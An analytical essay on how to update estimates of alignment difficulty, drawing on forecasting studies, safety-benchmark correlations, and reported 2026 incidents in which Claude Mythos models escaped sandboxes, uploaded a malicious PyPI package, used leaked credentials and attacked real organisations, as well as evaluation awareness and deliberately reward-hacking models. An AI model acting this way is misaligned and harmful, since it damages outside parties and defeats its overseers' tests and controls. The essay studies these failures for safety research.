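Each new generation of AI that people use without catastrophe might seem to show that alignment is going well. Barnett makes a version of this argument about GPT-4. GPT-4 could be hiding its real aims, but he finds it more plausible that its good behaviour in training carries over to new situations, as a person's would.

This kind of evidence accumulates slowly. Suppose each new generation has a 2% chance of causing a disaster if alignment is hard and a 0.1% chance if it is easy. Ten generations without a disaster would then be only 1.2 times as probable if alignment is easy as if it is hard. Someone who started at 50% that alignment is hard would end at about 45%.

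Some people think even this is too generous. If a misaligned AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win, quiet years would be equally probable whether alignment is easy or hard, so the likelihood ratio would be exactly 1. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that good behaviour today is no reassurance, because an AI could act nicely 95% of the time now for many reasons that would not lead to a good outcome later. Wesley compared the situation to a car with a stuck accelerator. The driver is still steering and has not crashed, but that is a poor reason to expect the next hour to go well.

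*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a LessWrong post, reproduces the opposing view from a November 2025 essay by Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers vague theoretical arguments and parables where readers would expect evidence. The complaint has some force, because good behaviour cannot count against a theory that predicts it right up to the disaster. But it does not apply to everyone who is worried, since most of the concerned participants in 2023 said they would lower their estimates if no evaluator found by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown.

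### Is it still hard to kill everyone?

Many skeptics would accept that AI might become hostile and still expect people to survive, because humans live in too many places. Claire mentioned Iqaluit, a Canadian town of nearly 10,000 people with no road access. Ike estimated that about three-quarters of Papua New Guinea's population, more than seven million people, live by subsistence in the countryside. In the study, an event that left survivors counted as an existential catastrophe only if it kept the world's population below one million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. A virus that killed 99.9% of humanity would leave about eight million people alive.

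The study's forecasts help show how much this argument matters. Skeptics gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years and a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe, while the concerned group gave 32% and 20%. Dividing each group's second figure by its first gives the approximate chance that such a disaster would end civilisation, which is 12% for skeptics and 63% for the concerned. The calculation is rough because extinction could also happen slowly, and Blake questioned why an AI that never dies would be in a hurry.

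Capability evidence could change the skeptics' 12% estimate of the chance that an AI disaster on this scale would become an existential catastrophe. If they raised it to 100%, their overall estimate of existential catastrophe would rise about eightfold, to 1%. If the concerned did the same, theirs would rise to 32%. The camps would still differ by a factor of 32, down from 167, because most of their disagreement is about whether the disaster happens.

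Vincent thought that hacking skill might be enough to cause a catastrophe. An AI that was better than any person at finding unknown software flaws, could copy itself and had some freedom to act would already be very destructive. It could then improve itself on the computers it had taken over, and make biological weapons by ordering from automated laboratories or tricking people into mailing dangerous pathogens. METR's time horizons include cybersecurity tasks, so their rapid growth is some evidence about the hacking skill this scenario requires.

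Hacking skill also helps defenders. James compared society to an immune system in which some AI systems search for misaligned ones. In the study, the "Cyberattacks" question had no value of information for the median skeptic and almost none for the median concerned participant.

Biological capability is closer to what the skeptics said would worry them. They would raise their estimates about fourfold if superforecasters came to expect a technology able to kill everyone. But Gus thought that carrying out a plan to kill everyone would be at least as hard as thinking of it, and an AI that knows how to design a pathogen still has to make it, spread it and reach the people who hide. Riley expected all this to take few resources for an advanced civilisation that did not care about the consequences, perhaps no more than a small laboratory has.

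A robotics result may not change the estimated risk of catastrophe, even for a skeptic who doubted that AI could act in the physical world. Flint, one such skeptic, thought extinction would require AI with a major physical presence in people's lives, but would have kept the same 1.1% estimate of catastrophe whether or not a robot could assemble a complicated model car by 2030. Flint already gave the robot a 75% chance of success, and a machine that can build a model car is still a long way from running a power station without people.

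Pascal, from the concerned camp, asked whether skeptics would change their minds if AI could kill everyone using less than 0.1% of the resources it controlled. Flint would, and Claire might. Claire said people mostly leave ants alone but might not if getting rid of them took almost no resources. Pascal then made a rough estimate. If AI raised world output by 15% a year for 30 years, the economy would be about 66 times as large, and Pascal doubted that less than 0.1% would be enough to kill everyone without radically new technology. At 30% a year, the economy would be more than 2,600 times as large, and Pascal thought it fairly likely that less than 0.1% would be enough.

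On Pascal's scale, economic growth is evidence about the catastrophe factor, but only about whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. In another discussion, Kim argued that the more powerful an AI is, the less it needs to get rid of people, so the systems most able to kill everyone may be the least likely to try. Xander thought a superintelligent AI would have a reason to take the Earth from people while it was first expanding to other planets, because it would be shortest of resources then.

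### Would people respond in time?

Even a misaligned AI with lethal technology would have to overcome resistance from people and other machines to cause a catastrophe. Barnett doubts that any single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects misaligned AI systems to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade with people, as genetically engineered humans with superior minds probably would. On this view, the useful capability measure is the best system's lead over its rivals. A sudden large lead for one developer's system would be alarming, but rising scores would not be if many developers' systems improved together.

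Barnett also thinks governments will act strongly without further urging, since he finds it hard to name a technology that society clearly regulates too little. A commenter suggested synthetic biology and research that makes viruses more dangerous as examples. In the 2023 study, the skeptics tended to expect guardrails and an effective response to early harm. James noted that warnings can prompt people to prevent the harm they predict, and James's low estimate depended partly on safety researchers being worried enough to work on the problem.

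The speed of AI progress matters for regulation as much as it does for safety research. The route to catastrophe that Pascal considered most likely began with economic growth of 15% a year. Growth would pass 100% a year one to ten years later, and AI would become able to cause an existential catastrophe one to ten years after that. People would therefore have two to 20 years of warning. Riley thought that regulation usually comes years after the first problems appear. With that delay, it would arrive in time if people had 20 years of warning, but too late if they had two.

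## Why do tests of model behavior not settle how hard alignment is?

Capability results bear on misalignment only indirectly, so forecasters might prefer to look at how AI systems behave. Developers already test this by putting a model in a situation where it could cheat, lie or break a rule, and counting how often it does. The result is evidence that alignment is hard only if it would be more likely in a world where alignment is hard than in one where it is easy. It also has to carry over to stronger systems, because P(M|A) is about AI that does not exist yet.

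### Easy, hard now, or hard later

Anthropic described this second difficulty in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), years before its models could do a day's work unaided. The essay set out three scenarios. In the optimistic one, methods that existed in 2023 are already largely enough to align advanced AI. One of these methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, and preventing it takes a large but achievable scientific effort. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more intelligent than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists.

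Suppose a new model breaks rules less often than the one before it. If alignment is easy, this result is likely, say with probability 0.9. If alignment is hard but the hard problems appear only in much stronger systems, developers could still fix most of the faults in today's models, so the probability might be 0.6. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 in favor of alignment being easy. That would lower a 50% probability that alignment is hard to 40%, and an 80% probability to 73%.

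The same result is much stronger evidence against a third possibility, that alignment is hard and the problems are already visible. In that case developers would struggle to bring the rate down, and the probability of a fall might be only 0.1. The table starts by giving each possibility an equal probability. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Possibility | Chance before | Probability of a falling rate | Chance after |
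|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 33% | 0.9 | 56% |
| Alignment is hard, and the problems already show | 33% | 0.1 | 6% |
| Alignment is hard, but the problems appear later | 33% | 0.6 | 38% |

The total chance that alignment is hard falls from 67% to 44%, but most of the remaining chance comes from difficulties that tests on current models can hardly detect. For anyone who thinks the later problems leave no trace in current models, a falling rate is no better evidence than years without a disaster. Further drops in the rate are also weaker evidence than the first, because a developer who has learned to fix one model's faults will probably fix the next one's too.

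A rate that does not fall would be more informative than one that does. With these numbers, it is four times as probable if the hard problems come later (0.4) as if alignment is easy (0.1).

### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

Some safety tests cannot separate these possibilities because they mostly measure general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked a wide range of safety benchmarks for this problem. They first combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, into a single capability score for each model. To do this they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This score captured about 71% of the variation among the models.

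Next, they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the two orders are the same, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. In the table, a higher score on a benchmark always means a safer model.

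| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long passages, for research on supervising strong AI (QuALITY) | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral norms (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer in conversation (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
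| Stating confidence that matches accuracy (calibration error) | 20.1% |
| Resisting human-written prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Not seeking power in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −46.1% |
| Not repeating the answer a user prefers (sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely. A company could train a larger model, do nothing extra for safety, and advertise the better scores as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call *safetywashing*. The 2022 tournament also used QuALITY, at the top of the table, for one of its capability questions. A forecasting question about a benchmark that tracks capability this closely is another capability proxy, even if its subject sounds related to safety.

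The formula used to score a test can determine what it measures. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and always claims 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always claims 60%. The second model is perfectly calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right, but its score of 0.24 is worse than the first model's 0.05. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration alone.

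Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a high correlation between a benchmark and capability could still be good news. If the benchmark captures a real safety property, more capable models will probably have more of that property without special effort. But ETHICS tests whether a model recognises a moral consideration, not whether it acts on one, and Barnett and Yudkowsky disagree about that difference. More capable models did worse on two tests of how models tend to behave, one of power-seeking in games and one of sycophancy.

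These correlations describe models from 2024 or earlier, made by companies that put different amounts of effort into safety. They do not show what a developer can achieve by trying. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) reported that more capable models were also better aligned on several measures, including how well they followed their developers' written specifications, but described the improvement as too small to match the higher stakes.

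Anthropic made a similar point that spring in its system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. According to hugobowne's summary in *Section 4a*, Anthropic found that the model was its best aligned by a significant margin and probably also posed its greatest alignment-related risk. If harmful actions become ten times rarer but each does twenty times as much damage, the expected damage doubles.

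### The fall from 39% to 3.1%

Claude Mythos is Anthropic's most capable line of models. Claude Fable is the same underlying model with extra safeguards against misuse so that everyone can use it, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). One Anthropic test places a model in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it, and counts how often the model uses outside credentials or files. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1%.

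Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the new model was also better at finding security flaws in software, so weaker ability does not explain its better behaviour. The thirteenfold fall in sandbox escapes is good evidence that developers can fix problems they can see, but much weaker evidence about problems that have yet to appear. Anthropic made sandbox escapes a standard part of its pre-release tests between the two models, so some of the fall may reflect training aimed at this kind of behaviour.

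### Failures that the audits missed

A series of real incidents led to that change. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its models broke into outside organisations' systems during hacking exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find data hidden on a fictional target. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

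In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Throughout, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic had earlier suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It tested that explanation by rerunning a model from points in its transcript with edited evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. Only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Anthropic calls this fault *biased reasoning*, in which the model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing the task. The company now regrets relying so heavily on what a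 model said it believed.

In a separate incident in July, Mythos 5 took part in a hacking exercise at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the exercise in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

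Tests before release had not revealed anything this severe. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic described the model's behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. After the incidents, the company built simulations that recreated parts of them, and the two models behaved very differently in those simulations.

| Model | Severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | Attempted to cross a sandbox boundary |
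|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the boundary, but it took a severely harmful action in a third of the hacking runs. A forecaster who saw only one of these results would misjudge the model's behaviour. The percentages are also a poor guide to how often bad behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because an AI auditor was trying to provoke it and the tasks had no legitimate solution.

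Anthropic's search for a cause supports both optimists and pessimists. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. The other was not, and Anthropic's staff found it much more usable. It scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, so the company released it. Anthropic now considers that decision a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more such tasks averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

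A known method therefore works on the fault, as we would expect if alignment is easy or moderately hard. But the tests the company relied on could not distinguish a difference that mattered from noise. The choice also shows how a solvable problem can go unsolved when users find the less aligned version more pleasant.

The assessment's best evidence for optimism is that biased reasoning fell to averages of 1.7 for Opus 5 and 1.6 for Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic had not been tracking it closely when it trained them. Developers can reduce almost any behaviour they measure, so a fall in one they were not measuring is less likely to come from a fix for that behaviour alone and more likely to reflect better training in general. Under the earlier illustration, this fall deserves a likelihood ratio above 1.5.

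Even so, the incidents led Anthropic to change its assessment. When it released Mythos 5.1 in September, it rated the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low. The original rating had depended on tests that missed the problem.

### When a model suspects a test

An AI may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*, and by October 2025 it had already made some test results unusable. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld full results from scenarios that tempted the model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a financial crime. The model had often said that it recognised the scenarios as tests, and Anthropic did not trust that its behaviour in them represented what it would do in a real emergency.

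Anthropic now also looks for signs that a model is aware of being tested but does not say so. An investigator with tools that read the model's internal activity examines each test transcript, and a judge scores how far the awareness shaped a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share of transcripts scoring six or more out of ten was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The newest model also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. In a separate test by the UK institute, described in its December 2026 *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

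cheema's complaint is that Anthropic does not estimate how much this awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction. A simple calculation shows why the size matters. Suppose Mythos 5.2 never leaves its sandbox when it suspects a test, and suspects one in 43% of scenarios. The observed 3.1% would then come entirely from the other 57%, where the true rate would be 5.4%. That is still far below the 39% for Mythos 5. If the model suspected a test in 96% of scenarios, the rate in the remaining 4% could be as high as 78%. The two shares come from different tests, and a model that considers the possibility of a test may still ignore it, so the second figure is only an upper limit.

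Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In Anthropic's recreated hacking exercise, every run with a severely harmful action involved the model concluding that something in the situation was fake. Mythos 5 concluded that the whole environment was fake in 76% of those runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. The exercise was a simulation, so the models were right that something was fake. A model that suspects this might behave recklessly because it thinks nobody can get hurt, or carefully because it thinks somebody is grading it.

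According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models did better in the recreated incidents because of improved training or because they were aware of the test. The improvement should carry over to real use if it came from training, but it may disappear there if it came from test awareness.

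Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right for Mythos 5, which gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were not real. A harmful action in a suspected test still shows what the model will do once it concludes that the harm does not count. Good behaviour in a suspected test is less informative than bad behaviour.

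### Where Leike, Hubinger and Yudkowsky part

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, thinks the problem increasingly looks solvable. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he recalls that the growing use of reinforcement learning could have gone badly. People had long feared that such training would make AI act independently, adopt harmful intermediate goals, and learn to deceive. Some early models seemed to confirm these fears. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on tests of its own code, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 often deceived or lied. Leike therefore sees reinforcement learning as a test that alignment might have failed, and he is more optimistic now than when he first wrote about the subject in 2022.

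Leike's view implies that faults will appear in current models and that further work will fix them. The Mythos episode, which happened after he wrote, fits this. But Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes his warning that a solvable problem still needs somebody to solve it. In the same article, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. He thinks political will for international coordination and large investments in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. If he is right, estimating P(M|A) partly means forecasting effort, and a falling rate of bad behaviour at one careful company does not show how hard its competitors will try.

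Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, argued in late 2025 that alignment remains hard. He considers most current models fairly well aligned, so he and Leike would probably agree about the next model's test scores. He worries about later systems, because people may be unable to check their work and their good behaviour may not last beyond training. These two problems also worried Wesley most in the 2023 study. Hubinger also worries that training on long tasks, such as running a business for months, could favour systems that gather money and influence, because these help with almost any goal.

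One reply to Hubinger is that researchers already have evidence about the hard part. Older warnings predicted that artificial intelligence would pursue its goals ruthlessly, but today's systems behave more like people, so confidence in those warnings should fall. This is a fair point against anyone who made that prediction, but it is weaker against Hubinger, because training on long tasks may be exactly what changes the human-like behaviour that models learned from text. The four incidents, which involved runs of about 10 to 34 hours, are a small piece of evidence for his view. Anthropic has since begun adapting its audits to include tests with thousands of steps.

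In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow an AI through training without choosing what it will want, so its preferences will match theirs only in familiar conditions. They compare this to the human taste for sugar, which evolved because sugar provided energy, but which people now satisfy with sweeteners that provide almost none. They expect today's models to behave well most of the time and strangely some of the time, and Leike and Hubinger expect roughly the same.

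Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with the other two about the value of practice. They argue that researchers can learn only from AI that is too weak to kill everyone, and that the lessons must then work on the first attempt with AI that is strong enough. Hubinger accepts much of this danger but thinks people can prepare by studying models' inner workings and by building deliberately misaligned ones. Yudkowsky and Soares want developers to stop. For them, the fall from 39% to 3.1% has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Anyone who gives their argument substantial weight, even without being convinced, will reasonably be slow to change their estimate of how hard alignment is when current models behave better.

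### Experiments that would be more informative

A better test would make the three positions predict different results. For example, a developer could give a series of increasingly large and capable models the same alignment training, then measure faults that the training did not target. If alignment is easy, the faults should shrink or stay constant as the models grow. A steady rise would favour Hubinger's position. Ren and colleagues use a similar method, but they compare models from many developers, so differences in training obscure the effect of scale. Yudkowsky and Soares could still object that a sudden change may occur in models larger than any in the series.

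Researchers can also create the fault on purpose. Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged it to earn rewards by cheating, then gave it and eight ordinary models a simplified simulation of an earlier attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The altered model carried out the attack in 38% of runs (error bar roughly 26% to 52%), while the ordinary models never did. This suggests that a small fault in training can spread into serious misconduct. A harder test would hide a model like this among sound ones and ask auditors to find it without telling them how it differed. Repeated failure would weaken the case for any plan that depends on noticing a pessimistic scenario in time.

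Forecasters could score the audits themselves. Before each release, a developer would publish predictions of how often the model will do specified harmful things in real use, and outside evaluators would check them six months later. Unlike the answers to many alignment questions in the 2023 study, the scores would not depend on the opinions of experts whom only one camp trusts. Suppose an audit misses a severe fault 30% of the time if alignment is easy and 60% of the time if it is hard. One miss would then favour the hard view by two to one. Misses on three models would favour it by eight to one if they were independent, but audits by the same team probably share blind spots.

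Capability proxies would help researchers schedule these experiments. Researchers can test Hubinger's concern about long tasks only once developers can train models on them. If METR's trend continues, the time horizon will reach a working month by about August 2027. Models trained on month-long projects would give the first good evidence about whether such training favours systems that gather power.
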